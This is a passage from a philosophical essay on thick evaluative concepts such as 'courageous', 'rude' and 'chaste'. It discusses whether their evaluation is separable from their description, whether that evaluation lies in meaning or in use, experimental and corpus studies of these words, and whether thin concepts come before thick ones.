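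Their second pattern places a further evaluation inside the description. An act is courageous if it is good, the agent accepts harm or a risk of harm for goods that outweigh it, and any act with this feature is good because of it. The *global* evaluation is of the whole act, and the *embedded* evaluation is of what the agent hopes to achieve. For example, we would call a woman courageous for wading into a flooded river to save a child, but not a man who wades in to save his hat. People can see that a child is worth the risk and a hat isn't, even if they have no concept of courage. But an outsider with no idea of what is worth a risk could not tell which of the two we would call courageous.

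Elstein and Hurka similarly treat integrity as sticking to a significantly good goal despite distractions and temptations. A woman who devotes herself to her collection of beer mats when she could be helping to stop the rise of Nazism is persistent, but she does not show integrity.

According to Hurka, one advantage of such analyses is that they explain how a virtue differs from a related vice. Courageous and foolhardy people both take risks for a cause, but courage requires the cause to be good enough to justify the risk. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a defender of inseparability can agree that courage requires a good enough cause but deny that *good* is a component of the concept.

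The explanation also leaves out some kinds of recklessness. Suppose a man jumps into the river to save the child when he could have thrown her a rope lying at his feet. Her life outweighs the risk to him, so his act is courageous on this analysis, but most of us would call it reckless. We could add that the risk must be one he ought to take. This isn't circular, because we can judge whether somebody ought to take a risk without using the concept of courage. But then nobody could show courage in doing something wrong, and many people would say that a soldier who holds his post under fire is courageous even if he is fighting an unjust war. Elstein and Hurka consider changing their account of integrity so that a person need only believe, through no fault of his own, that his goal is good. A similar change might help with the soldier. They present their analyses as sketches, so these cases show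 that the sketch of courage needs more work, not that every analysis of this kind must fail.

### Kyle on expanded thin concepts

Both of these approaches connect the evaluation to the description with some form of "because". Brent Kyle, in *The Expansion View of Thick Concepts* (2020), argues that defenders of separability have no reason to do this. He thinks that a thick concept is a thin concept with something filled in. Someone who says "Chuck is ready" may mean that he is ready to party or ready for work, and either thought is fuller than what the word "ready" expresses by itself. Kyle suggests that thick terms work in the same way, so that "admirable" amounts to worthy *of admiration*, "kind" to good *to someone as an end*, and "courageous" to true *to a good cause despite risk*.

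If we remove "good" from "good to someone as an end", the remaining words do not describe any class of acts. So an outsider has no description to apply, although "good" is still a distinct component of the concept. Kyle thinks that even non-cognitivists can answer McDowell this way.

The man who ignored the rope was also true to a good cause despite risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that many reckless acts satisfy Kyle's rough analysis, and asks how he could exclude them without circularity. If he requires the risk to be worth taking, he faces the same problem about the soldier as Elstein and Hurka. If he requires the man to be true to his cause in a courageous way, he has used the concept he is analysing. It is also doubtful whether "true" is a thin concept here. Being true to a cause seems much the same as being loyal to it, and loyalty is as good an example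 of a thick concept as courage.

Defenders of separability can reply that a concept may have parts even if nobody can state them, because English may lack the words. This is fair, but we could say it about any concept, so it gives us no reason to believe that "courageous" has parts. They also argue that if we can build the many thick concepts from a few thin ones and some descriptions, we need fewer basic concepts and can explain how "selfish" both evaluates and describes.

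A better-informed outsider would be a harder test for all these analyses. Suppose a visitor knows which acts the locals think good and bad, and can recognise an overt sexual display. She learns that they strongly disapprove of a couple who embraced passionately in the front seats of a moving car. She still can't tell whether they would call it lewd, because they may object only to the danger on the road. Kirchin expects this sort of failure, because he thinks we cannot tell which descriptions are relevant to a thick concept unless we understand the evaluative point of the whole concept. On his view, a thin evaluation of part of the description isn't enough. A defender of separability would have to specify the locals' objection more closely, without using "lewd" or a near synonym. Nobody has proved this impossible, but the same difficulty arose with the doctor's vaccine and the cathedrals.

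### How a concept without parts could evaluate

According to inseparability, "brutal" has no evaluative component, so defenders of the view need to explain what it has in common with "bad". They also need to explain how thick terms describe, which they can do by pointing to what follows when the terms apply. For example, if an act was selfish, the agent gave herself some priority over others. This entailment doesn't make the description part of the concept. Being a horse entails not being a wombat, but nobody thinks the concept of a horse includes wombats.

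The evaluation is harder to explain, partly because we do not always use thick concepts to praise or criticise in the usual way. Suppose a salesman puts his foot in an elderly man's door and ignores repeated polite refusals, leaving only when the man shouts insults at him. The elderly man was rude, but the situation seems to have called for rudeness.

Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare the relation between "brutal" and "bad" to the relation between "red" and "coloured". The old definition of a human being as a rational animal adds rationality to the concept of an animal. We can't define "red" this way, because all that distinguishes red from the other colours is that it is red. If being brutal is likewise a specific way of being bad, then calling something brutal conveys more than calling it bad, and gives us the same sort of reason to disapprove, but "brutal" doesn't mean "bad" plus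 something else.

Harcourt and Thomas came to this view by criticising Christine Tappolet, who had analysed "courageous" on Burton's model, but with "admirable" in place of "good". She held that "admirable" has no analysis, because we can't state the description that would go into it. Harcourt and Thomas replied that nobody has stated the description that belongs in "courageous" either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "admirable" may just mean "worthy of admiration", in which case all three were wrong to think it has no analysis.

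The comparison with colour is imperfect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing can be red and yellow all over, but an act can be both selfish and brutal. The comparison also implies that everything rude is bad, since everything red is coloured. Harcourt and Thomas mean only that it is bad in some respect, which other considerations may outweigh. This is plausible for the elderly man, who may wish that he had not had to shout. It is less plausible for a cartoonist who insults a dictator, since the rudeness may be what makes the cartoon good. The cartoonist is equally a problem for any analysis on which "rude" includes "bad", such as one on Burton's model.

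Jonathan Dancy's view allows for the cartoonist. He thinks that thick and thin concepts both have *practical relevance*. We expect it to matter whether an act was courageous, and need no further facts to explain why, whereas water matters to someone in a desert only because of further facts, such as her thirst. So a person who understands "courageous" has to know both when the concept applies and what difference this makes in the circumstances. The difference can vary. For example, rudeness may count against one remark and in favour of another.

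However, when rudeness counts in favour of a remark, we do have to explain why, by mentioning the salesman or the dictator, much as we mention thirst in the case of water. Dancy could say that only the usual relevance of rudeness needs no explanation, but neither does the relevance of a medical treatment's being painful, and "painful" is plausibly a descriptive word. Objectionable thick terms are a further difficulty, because someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "chaste" may fully understand the word and not expect a person's chastity to matter at all.

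Debbie Roberts looks for what thick and thin concepts share in the properties they pick out. She counts a property as evaluative if it meets three conditions, which we can illustrate with rudeness:

- The property is linked by its nature to human concerns and purposes, as rudeness is to our wish for respect.
- Various more basic features can each give something the property, but none of them is necessary. People can be rude by interrupting or by pushing past someone.
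- These features don't guarantee the property. It isn't rude to interrupt a speaker because the building is on fire.

None of this requires rudeness to be bad, so Roberts has no difficulty with the cartoonist. But some properties that seem purely descriptive also meet her conditions, such as biological fitness, an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce. Thick fur may make one animal fit and speed may make another fit, but neither would do so in every environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the property of believing that lying is wrong, which different brain states might produce in different people. Roberts could answer that these properties are not linked to human concerns in the right way, but she would then have to explain what the right way is without calling it evaluative.

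On Kirchin's *liberal* view, a concept can be evaluative even when the speaker using it neither approves nor disapproves. If a critic calls a novel macabre just to say what sort of book it is, Kirchin thinks she still evaluates it, because she relies on an understanding of "macabre" that also covers its use in praise and blame. On this view, we can use the same concept of rudeness to condemn a guest, praise a cartoonist and classify a remark.

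It is unclear how many other concepts would become evaluative on this view. In his review, *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, Kyle describes an estate agent who mentions that a house has vaulted ceilings. She doesn't care about them, and mentions them only because some buyers like them and others do not. She too relies on an understanding of how people praise and criticise houses, but she does not seem to be evaluating this one. Another reviewer of Kirchin's book, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, gives the example of a sieve. Anyone who understands the word knows that people would have reason to complain if they asked for a bucket and got a sieve. Kirchin wants to exclude such words and leaves the decision to the judgment of the community, but he does not explain why the community should count "macabre" as evaluative and not "vaulted".

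Kyle's more serious objection is that a term's expressing approval in some uses and disapproval in others is no evidence against separability. "Good liar" obviously has "good" as a part, yet people can use it to criticise someone. Something similar may be true of "rude". Suppose that being rude means showing someone less respect than people normally deserve. The cartoonist was rude to the dictator in this sense, but did nothing bad if the dictator had forfeited the usual respect. The definition also explains why the black customer in the segregated restaurant was not rude, since he gave the white diners all the respect people normally deserve. It may well have other faults, but it has a distinct evaluative part, "deserve", and doesn't imply that rudeness is always bad.

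The reviewer who mentions sieves also doubts whether it makes sense to talk about the parts of a concept. On some theories, the content of a concept is just the property it picks out. Neither "courageous" nor "bachelor" would then have parts, so inseparability would be true for a reason unrelated to values.

### Criticising the concept "cute"

Blackburn thinks that inseparability is also morally harmful because it protects bad concepts from criticism. In *Ruling Passions*, he argues that people who call women "cute" are responding to a childlike, unthreatening appearance, or to signs that a woman is willing to be subservient to men. Men respond with admiration or desire, and other women with envy or imitation. Once we separate what they respond to from how they respond, we can say that this is a bad way to respond to an adult. If we refuse to separate the two, Blackburn argues, we can say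 only that some people perceive cuteness and react to it appropriately, while others do not. He calls this attitude a "conservative and ultimately self-serving complacency".

He is right that critics must be able to describe what people respond to, but this description need not be part of the concept "cute". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply in defense of inseparability, that "cute" may entail a general description, such as having to do with an unthreatening appearance, which does not exhaust what the concept describes. Critics can then object that no such feature makes admiration an appropriate response to a grown woman. They can also find out who gets called cute and how those people are then treated. If a company's managers call their female colleagues cute and never promote them, we can condemn this without a theory of what the concept consists of.

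An agreed analysis also wouldn't settle whether a concept is objectionable. If everyone accepted that "lewd" means "bad because of overt sexual display", people who use the word and people who avoid it would still disagree about whether such display is bad, and they would have to argue about sex, not about the structure of the concept. Blackburn's argument does count against the view that only people who share an outlook can understand what its concepts pick out, but inseparability does not require that view.

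## Whether the evaluation lies in a word's meaning or in its use

The analyses in section 6 make "good" or "bad" part of what a thick word means, and defenders of inseparability also think that thick words are evaluative in meaning. But people often convey things that their words don't mean. If someone asks a student whether she is coming to a party and she answers that she has to work, he will gather that she isn't coming, though she hasn't said so. Perhaps a person who calls a show lewd conveys disapproval in a similar way, and the word itself means only something like "sexually explicit".

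This question is about the evaluation of the whole act, or global evaluation (section 6). Someone who thinks that "courageous" doesn't mean "good" can still accept that its meaning includes an embedded evaluation, for instance that the goal is worth the risk.

### Three linguistic tests

One test is to deny the evaluation directly. "Teasing him was cruel and not bad in any way" sounds wrong. So does replying "Sure, courageous, and not good in any way for it" to someone who says that Sue was courageous to stand up to a racist on the bus. A contradiction would explain why these sound wrong. If "cruel" partly means "bad in a certain way", the speaker has said that the teasing was bad and then that it wasn't.

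Another test is to put the word into a negation, a question or a conditional. "Isolde is a widow" implies that her husband has died, but "Isolde isn't a widow" and "Is Isolde a widow?" do not. What a sentence asserts is normally lost in these constructions. People who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", but also to say "Isolde isn't chaste", to ask "Is Isolde chaste?", or to remark that if Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan. None of these last three sentences implies that she is chaste, yet all of them seem to convey approval of sexual restraint. Linguists say that such content *projects*.

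The remaining test suspends the evaluation indirectly. Someone might say, "Whether or not this is a good thing, we can truthfully and neutrally describe Isolde as chaste." The speaker seems to accept that Isolde is chaste while leaving open whether that is good. The philosopher Matti Eklund suggested a similar case in which a visitor complains that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hopes it will be lewd next year. She plainly doesn't think worse of a carnival for being lewd. Some people find these sentences acceptable only in a suitable context, and others may not accept them at all, so this test gives the least secure results of the three.

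### Five accounts of where the evaluation comes from

Philosophers have proposed at least five ways in which a thick word might convey its evaluation:

- *Part of what is said.* "Cruel" partly means "bad in a certain way", so an act can't be cruel without being bad in that way.
- *Presupposition.* The speaker takes the evaluation for granted, as a man who says "I don't regret joining the Communist Party" takes it for granted that he joined.
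- *Conventional implicature.* The meaning of the word adds the evaluation without affecting whether the sentence is true. "Shaq is tall but agile" is true whenever "Shaq is tall and agile" is true, but "but" adds that his agility is unexpected.
- *Conversational implicature.* Listeners work out the evaluation by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative and relevant, as in the exchange about the party.
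- *Background implication.* This is Väyrynen's view, from his book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). Everyone knows that people who use the word mostly accept a certain evaluation. Listeners therefore treat it as part of the background, although the word doesn't mean it and it is rarely the speaker's main point.

The table shows which results each account leads us to expect. It largely follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry Väyrynen wrote.

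| Account | Direct denial sounds wrong | Evaluation survives negation, questions and conditionals | Indirect suspension sounds acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of what is said | Yes | Only with further assumptions | No |
| Presupposition | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Conventional implicature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conversational implicature | No | No | Yes |
| Background implication | Yes | Yes | Yes |

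Blackburn has sometimes written as if the evaluation were a conversational implicature, but this account fits the examples poorly. A student asked whether she is coming can say, "I have to work, but I don't mean that I'm not coming." It sounds much worse to say, "Taking the last piece of cake is selfish, but I don't mean that it's bad in any way." Negation also affects the two cases differently. "I don't have to work" wouldn't suggest that the student isn't coming, but "not chaste" still conveys approval of chastity.

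If the evaluation were a conventional implicature, we would expect each thick word to have a neutral partner, the way "but" has "and". Hare thought we could invent such partners, but attempts to describe cruelty or lewdness in neutral words have repeatedly failed. It also sounds wrong to say, "Whether or not his agility is unexpected, Shaq is tall but agile", because "but" already implies that his agility is unexpected.

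Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic defend the view that the evaluation is presupposed. One difficulty for them is that listeners normally have to go along with what a speaker presupposes. If a man says he has to pick up his sister, people who didn't know he had one will accept that he does. But a speaker can have a reason to tell people that Isolde is chaste even when he knows they won't accept that chastity is good. On Väyrynen's account, the listeners don't have to accept anything.

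Väyrynen's account fits all three tests, but partly because it is so unspecific about how the evaluation arises. The encyclopedia calls it an umbrella view, which covers several kinds of background content. Väyrynen has to explain, for example, why "cruel" differs from "athletic", which people also tend to use evaluatively, as praise. "She's athletic, but I don't mean that's good in any way" sounds fine. Väyrynen answers that neutral uses of "cruel" are rare and that everyone knows it. That might explain some awkwardness, but it less obviously explains why a similar denial about "cruel" sounds like a contradiction.

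Grice's razor, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, is the principle that we should not add anything to a word's meaning when general principles of conversation already explain what speakers convey. It supports Väyrynen's view if his explanation works.

### Kyle's and Eklund's defences of evaluative meaning

Those who think the evaluation is part of what is said have to explain why people who reject that evaluation avoid "chaste" even in negations and questions. Brent Kyle explains the two cases separately. For negations, he compares "Isolde isn't chaste" with "He isn't happy", which strictly means only that he lacks happiness, though listeners usually take it to mean that he is unhappy. "Isolde isn't chaste" similarly suggests that she is unchaste, and people who object to the word don't want to suggest that about anybody.

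Asking whether Isolde is chaste, or starting a sentence with "If Isolde is chaste", suggests that she may well be. If "chaste" means "good for showing sexual restraint", then people who see nothing good in such restraint must think that nobody is chaste. So they will not ask whether Isolde is chaste, just as an atheist will not ask whether gardening on a Sunday is sinful.

Väyrynen objects that Kyle needs two mechanisms when one would be enough. That seems a fairly small drawback, because Kyle did not invent either of them to rescue his theory. The encyclopedia also mentions a proposal by Katharina Felka and Nils Franzén (2024) to explain the reluctance by a single principle, Grice's maxim about how much information to give.

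Eklund's defence is that a thick word's meaning contains an evaluation, and that a speaker who chooses the word also shows that she endorses evaluating things in that way. The question "Is Isolde chaste?" only has to convey the endorsement, so the evaluation can still be part of what someone says with "Isolde is chaste". But this doesn't help with the sentence that begins "Whether or not this is a good thing", because its speaker leaves open both the evaluation and her endorsement of it.

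A defender could reply that this speaker is not using the word literally. She might mean "what people call chaste", much as Hare thought we could neutralise "rude" by putting it in scare quotes. The visitor to the carnival could be using "lewd" in the same way. This reply is hard to refute because we have no independent way to tell when people are using "chaste" literally. It also makes indirect suspension weaker evidence than the table suggests.

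The same reply can be given when people use a thick word to convey the opposite of its usual evaluation. Blackburn points out that "frugal", normally a compliment, is a criticism of someone whose main job is to offer hospitality. The word may still have a favourable meaning here, even though the speaker uses it to criticise.

Kyle's answer about questions, however, has an awkward consequence. If the objectors are right that sexual restraint isn't good in any way, then no one has ever been chaste, not even nuns who kept their vows for life. Eklund doubts that we should treat objectionable words as applying to nothing. He considers the more radical possibility that the meaning of "chaste" is inconsistent. Its rules would let us call people chaste if they show sexual restraint, and also let us infer that they are good because of it, even if they aren't. A competent speaker could then call such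 a nun chaste while rejecting the inference. But if following a word's meaning can lead from truth to falsehood, then cruel acts aren't guaranteed to be bad just because "cruel" has an evaluative meaning.

### How slurs differ

Hare compared thick words to slurs in his reply to Foot, but the two behave differently in some of these tests. Someone who reports that Pam thinks Madonna's show is lewd can add that he sees nothing bad in it, and he conveys no disapproval of his own. But slurs can offend even inside quotation marks, and if he reports that Pam called Hans a kraut, he seems to share the contempt even if he adds that Hans is a fine person.

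Slurs also resist indirect suspension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the neutral description of Isolde with a similar sentence about Hans, in which the speaker leaves open whether being a kraut is bad and claims to use the word neutrally. The sentence about Hans sounds notably worse. Another difference is that contempt is often the main point of using a slur, whereas a person who calls a speech rude may mainly want to describe it.

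Cepollaro and Stojanovic explain both slurs and thick words by presupposition. But if slurs are tied more tightly to contempt than thick words are to their evaluations, we can't fault a theory of thick words just because it doesn't extend to slurs. Nor can we assume that what Hare said about slurs applies to "rude".

### Asking people whether a speaker contradicts herself

Until recently, philosophers relied on their own sense of which sentences sound wrong. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) asked ordinary speakers instead. They recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training exercise on what "contradict" means. Participants read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy" and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely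 not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

The researchers used six negative words (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish and vicious) and six positive ones (compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest and virtuous). Some participants read about a person's character and others about her behaviour. For comparison, a third group read sentences that take back part of a word's meaning, for instance by calling something a couch and then disclaiming that it is furniture. Others read sentences that take back a conversational implicature. For example, a speaker says that Zoe ate some of the cookies and adds that she isn't denying that Zoe ate them all.

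| What the speaker takes back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning | 7.33 |
| Evaluation in a negative word, of behaviour | 7.29 |
| Evaluation in a negative word, of character | 7.21 |
| Evaluation in a positive word, of character | 6.22 |
| Evaluation in a positive word, of behaviour | 5.98 |
| General conversational implicature | 3.04 |
| Conversational implicature that depends on the occasion | 2.70 |

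These results are strong evidence against treating the evaluation as a conversational implicature. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the evidence favours placing the evaluation in the word's meaning, although thick words as a group scored slightly but significantly lower than the couch example and the others like it. The negative thick words alone did not differ significantly from those examples.

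The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it included no presuppositions or conventional implicatures for comparison. Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge that both are hard to take back without sounding contradictory. The ratings also don't refute Väyrynen. Willemsen and Reuter attribute to him the view that the evaluation is a general conversational implicature, but he denies this in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry because speakers can't cancel the evaluation directly.

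The averages also hide considerable variation. "Cruel" scored 8.05 for behaviour and "honest" only 5.12. Answers to "honest" varied so widely (a standard deviation of 3.07) that people seem to have disagreed about it rather than found it half contradictory. A sentence about a lake that was supposed to be a plain contradiction averaged only 6.10.

### Why positive words are easier to take back

Each of the six negative words scored higher than its positive counterpart. Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022), in *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, found that the difference persisted across kinds of sentence, including general statements such as "People are rude", and also appeared with the thin words "good" and "bad".

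This last result affects how we interpret the others. Hardly anyone doubts that "good" is evaluative in meaning. If people still find it easier to take back the praise in "good" than the criticism in "bad", they may find it easier to take back the praise in "honest" for reasons unrelated to whether the evaluation lies in the word's meaning or in its use.

Willemsen and Reuter first suggested that people can easily think of someone being too honest, but not of someone being cruel in a good way. Participants took slightly longer over the positive words, as if searching for such cases. But the difference between positive and negative words also appeared when they described character, even though honesty as a character trait is harder to fault than a single honest remark. Willemsen and Reuter also suggested that people are less willing to let a speaker take back criticism, because it can damage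 someone's reputation.

A later explanation is that we expect people to behave decently. A cashier who hands over the right change is honest, but few of us would praise her for it. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments that tested this explanation. One varied whether a person's behaviour merely met expectations or exceeded them. Participants heard the same positive word as conveying little or no praise when the behaviour met expectations, and a lot when it exceeded them. We don't expect everyone to be somewhat cruel, so "cruel" has no similar use in which it conveys little or no criticism.

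It is less clear that the difference is general. *Thickness is more than affective valence*, published in *Cognitive Science* in February 2026, reports no reliable difference between positive and negative thick words in English, Dutch and Italian, or among moral, aesthetic and epistemic ones. It combines a test like Willemsen and Reuter's with data on how people complete sentences and which words they associate with one another. Thick words still behaved differently from descriptive words with equally pleasant or unpleasant associations, so these associations alone can't explain their effects.

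### "Truly" and "really" in large collections of text

Another way to study thick words is to look at which words appear alongside them. Programs that score words as positive or negative cannot pick out thick words, since one common dictionary gives "honest" the same score as "sunny", and "rude" the same score as "moldy". Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, hypothesized that people use "truly" and "really" to stress an evaluation, which would make "truly honest" more common than "truly sunny".

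They counted both phrases for 45 adjectives in a large collection of American English. For every thousand uses of "cruel", for example, they found "truly cruel" 0.40 times and "really cruel" 3.57 times. The averages over all the adjectives were about 0.84 and 5.60. Dividing the rates for "cruel" by these averages gives scores of 0.48 and 0.64, and its overall score is the average of the two, 0.56.

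Thin words averaged 2.31, aesthetic and other non-moral thick words such as "ugly" and "boring" averaged 1.75, and moral thick words averaged 0.99. Words with merely pleasant or unpleasant associations averaged 0.25, and plain descriptive words 0.22. "Very" showed no such pattern, since people wrote "very narrow" about as often as "very rude", relative to how often they used each adjective.

The researchers left out two extreme cases, "awful" and "disgusting", and fitted a statistical model that used the scores to sort the remaining 43 adjectives into evaluative and non-evaluative. The model classified 39 (90.7%) correctly, whereas calling them all evaluative would have got 24 right. It misclassified "rich", "loud", "friendly" and "cruel".

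The last mistake is striking because "cruel" was the word whose evaluation Willemsen and Reuter's participants found hardest to take back, and philosophers use it as a standard example of a thick concept. The model also gave "lewd" only an 8% chance of being evaluative. Reuter and colleagues admit that "truly" and "really" have other uses too. "Truly rich" means having an enormous amount of money, and "truly disgusting" may be common simply because it is a set phrase. The method therefore seems better at separating groups of words than at deciding a disputed case.

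If everyone who says "cruel" means to condemn, people will have reason to stress the condemnation whether or not the word means "bad". Evidence that they stress it therefore couldn't show whether the evaluation lies in the word's meaning or in its use. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* found that the words a thick term tends to occur with help to predict how easily people can take back its evaluation, but this finding fits both views. Väyrynen would expect it because he thinks the evaluation depends on what people usually do with the word. If the evaluation were instead part of the word's meaning, people would still tend to use the word in ways that fit that meaning.

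### What nobody has tested yet

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on where the evaluation comes from have so far concentrated on cancelling it directly. The view that the evaluation is part of a word's meaning and the view that it is a background implication differ most clearly over the sentence "Whether or not this is a good thing, Isolde is chaste", but there are still only philosophers' intuitions about whether people accept it. Willemsen and colleagues came closer in 2024 with an adapted test in which participants judged whether a speaker could convincingly claim to be neutral. Many thought so for positive words and very few for negative ones, but either view could explain this by expectations of ordinary decency.

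Willemsen and Reuter also left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, to avoid evaluations that many people reject. That made the results easier to interpret, but it removed "chaste" and "lewd", on which the arguments about projection and suspension mostly rest. A better experiment would compare people who accept traditional sexual morality with people who reject it, and ask both groups about negations, questions and "whether or not" sentences. It would also include presuppositions and words like "but" for comparison.

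Thick words may not all work alike. "Whether or not it's a bad thing, we can neutrally describe him as cruel" sounds stranger than the sentence about Isolde. If most people agree, "cruel" might mean something evaluative even if "chaste" doesn't.

### What follows for the is-ought gap

Foot's inference from giving offence to being rude refutes the is-ought gap only if the evaluation is part of what a speaker asserts by calling something rude (see section 2). If the word's meaning merely triggers the evaluation, as on the conventional implicature account, the inference goes from a descriptive sentence to an evaluative one, but the thoughts that both sentences express are descriptive.

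If the evaluation comes only from a word's use, the gap between descriptive and evaluative sentences remains. "He was rude" would follow from a description because it is another description. To conclude that he behaved badly, we would need the further premise that rudeness is bad, as Hare always said. People could accept this premise, and nothing about the use of "rude" would make it false.

Väyrynen thinks thick concepts lose much of their wider importance if his view is right. If "cruel" is a descriptive word that people use to condemn, then "the guard was cruel" can state a fact without showing that any value is a fact. And McDowell's outsider may lack only a descriptive concept, as in the comparison with pain in section 5.

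This conclusion assumes that what is true of the words is also true of the concepts, which Eklund and others question. A person who thinks of an act as cruel might be thinking something evaluative even if evaluation isn't part of the meaning of the English word "cruel". There might also be evaluative properties, such as cruelty, that we can't divide into a fact and a value. Studying which sentences sound wrong could not rule them out.

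## Whether thin concepts come before thick ones

If "cruel" is a descriptive word that people merely use to condemn, someone could understand it without having the concept of badness. Many philosophers have assumed a closer connection. Elstein and Hurka (2009) recall that Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore, W. D. Ross and C. D. Broad thought a few thin concepts were enough to express every moral judgment. According to Hurka (2014), philosophers of this school either analysed a word like "courageous" into a basic concept plus a description or denied that it was normative. If they were right, moral philosophers can study what is right and good before they study courage, but if we understand "good" only through concepts like courage, they should probably start with courage.

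### Priority in understanding and in explanation

One concept is prior to another in understanding if we can grasp the first without the second, but not the second without the first. A person can understand "red" without having heard of scarlet, but nobody fully understands "scarlet" without knowing that it is a kind of red. Priority in explanation is about what makes something the case. In this sense scarlet comes before red, since a scarlet coat is red because it is scarlet, not the other way around.

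The same could be true of "bad" and "cruel". Perhaps nobody can grasp "cruel" without grasping "bad", even though acts are bad because they are cruel. "It was bad because it was cruel" sounds like a good explanation. People who think that "cruel" partly means "bad" can accept it too, although it may seem awkward for them because it resembles "he is unmarried because he is a bachelor". "Cruel" also tells us that somebody suffered and that the agent wanted the suffering or didn't mind it, so the speaker has said something about what made the act bad. A defender of the analysis can say that the suffering and the agent's attitude make the act bad, and that these together with the badness make it cruel. The way people talk is therefore compatible with either order of explanation.

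### Four views

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four views about priority:

- *Thin centralism.* Thin concepts are prior to thick ones in understanding, in explanation, or in both. Hare, Blackburn, Elstein and Hurka, and Michael Smith hold this view.
- *Interdependence.* Thick and thin concepts depend on each other. The encyclopedia attributes this view to Susan Hurley, who wrote *Natural Reasons* (1989), and to Jonathan Dancy.
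- *Thick centralism.* Thick concepts are prior to thin ones. Few philosophers say so explicitly, but Sophie Grace Chappell and Julia Annas come close.
- *No interesting relation.* In general, thick and thin concepts neither depend on each other nor come in any order. This is Väyrynen's view.

Hurley used "non-centralism" for the rejection of thin centralism, so her term covers all of the last three views. Väyrynen uses it only for his own view, so Hurley is not a non-centralist in his sense.

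Thin centralism has the advantage of needing only a few basic evaluative concepts, because there are far fewer thin concepts than thick ones. Thin concepts also seem to let people with different outlooks disagree with each other. Someone who praises chastity and someone who never uses the word can still argue about whether sexual restraint is good. If each of them understood "good" only through the thick concepts of their own culture, they might mean different things by it. A thick centralist could answer that they probably share other thick concepts, such as kindness and cruelty, and that these are enough to give "good" a shared meaning.

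Hurley argued for her view by comparing evaluative concepts with colours. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought nobody could understand what colour is without the concept of some particular colour, such as red or green. Similarly, it is hard to see what "good" could mean to someone who had no concepts like kind, brave or delicious.

A thick centralist could accept this much too. To support interdependence, the comparison must also show that no one could grasp "red" without grasping "colour". A child might always pick out the red bricks but have no idea that red and blue are alike in a way that red and square are not. If we think she doesn't yet have the concept of red, the comparison does support interdependence. By the same reasoning, a person who could pick out kind acts but didn't see that kindness and courage are both ways of being good would not fully understand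 "kind".

The comparison shows at most that "good" depends on some more specific evaluative concepts, which needn't be as descriptive as "courageous". Christine Tappolet thinks that understanding "good" requires concepts such as "pleasant" and "admirable". If "admirable" just means "worthy of admiration", it has very little descriptive content, and a thin centralist could perhaps count it as thin.

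Finding out which words children learn first wouldn't settle whether thin concepts come before thick ones either. A two-year-old may say "bad" before she says "mean", but she may use it for anything that gets her told off, including spilling her milk. Many children learn "dog" before "animal", but that doesn't show that a biologist needs the concept of a dog to say what an animal is.

Väyrynen's position depends on his view that "cruel" conveys badness only through its use. If he is right, we can understand either "cruel" or "bad" without the other. Anyone who thinks "cruel" has an evaluative meaning will need a different reason to accept his view about priority.

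### An honest but unkind answer

Suppose a man asks his sister, at his sixtieth birthday party, whether the novel he has spent ten years writing is any good. She says no, and he is crushed. Her answer was honest but unkind. Should she have given it?

For a thin centralist such as Hurka, the answer was good in one way and bad in another. This describes honesty and kindness in the same terms, so we can ask which matters more here. To decide, we have to look again at how much she hurt him and what he stood to gain from the truth. Someone who analyses "honest" with the help of "good" must also say when people ought to do what is good in some way.

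Hurley's own account of "ought" starts from specific values. She thinks a person ought to do whatever is favoured by the theory that best explains how values such as honesty and kindness are related. The sister could begin with cases where the right choice is clear. A dinner guest may praise a dull meal, but a doctor shouldn't lie to a patient who asks whether the treatment is working. Perhaps honesty matters more when the other person has a decision to make. Then she ought to tell her brother the truth if he is about to spend his savings on having the novel printed, but she could wait if he only wants to enjoy his party. This reasoning relies on judgments about what the guest and the doctor ought to do, so it doesn't derive "ought" from thick concepts alone. Hurley can accept that, because she doesn't think thick concepts come first.

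Thick centralists could borrow from Rosalind Hursthouse, who holds that an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. She argues that we can derive an instruction from each virtue and vice, such as to do what is honest and not to do what is mean. Here the instructions seem to conflict. More specific thick concepts may help. A lie might have been patronising and a blunt answer at the party tactless, whereas a gentle answer the next morning would have been neither. But if waiting would have been cowardly and answering cruel, these concepts only describe the conflict in more detail. Hursthouse also recommends asking people morally better than ourselves, though they would still have to decide between honesty and kindness.

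On Väyrynen's view, the sister needs further premises, such as that honesty counts in favour of an answer and unkindness counts against it. The concepts of honesty and unkindness do not guarantee these premises. This is an advantage of his view in cases where honesty seems to count for nothing, as when an informer truthfully tells the secret police where a family is hiding. Kirchin rejects Väyrynen's view of evaluation but also thinks that honest acts are not always good. He therefore denies that honesty is related to goodness as red is to colour. A thin centralist could reply that the informer told the truth but did not show the virtue of honesty.

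None of the four views determines what the sister should have done. I think Hurley's view best describes how people would argue about that, but the view could be right about deliberation even if someone could understand "unkind" without having the concept of "ought".

### Why separability and thin centralism are independent

Philosophers who think that a thick concept has distinct parts usually also think that thin concepts come first. Kirchin holds that the first view commits them to the second. We can define human beings as rational animals only if we can understand "rational" and "animal" first. Likewise, if "kind" consists of "good" and a description, we must be able to understand "good" before "kind".

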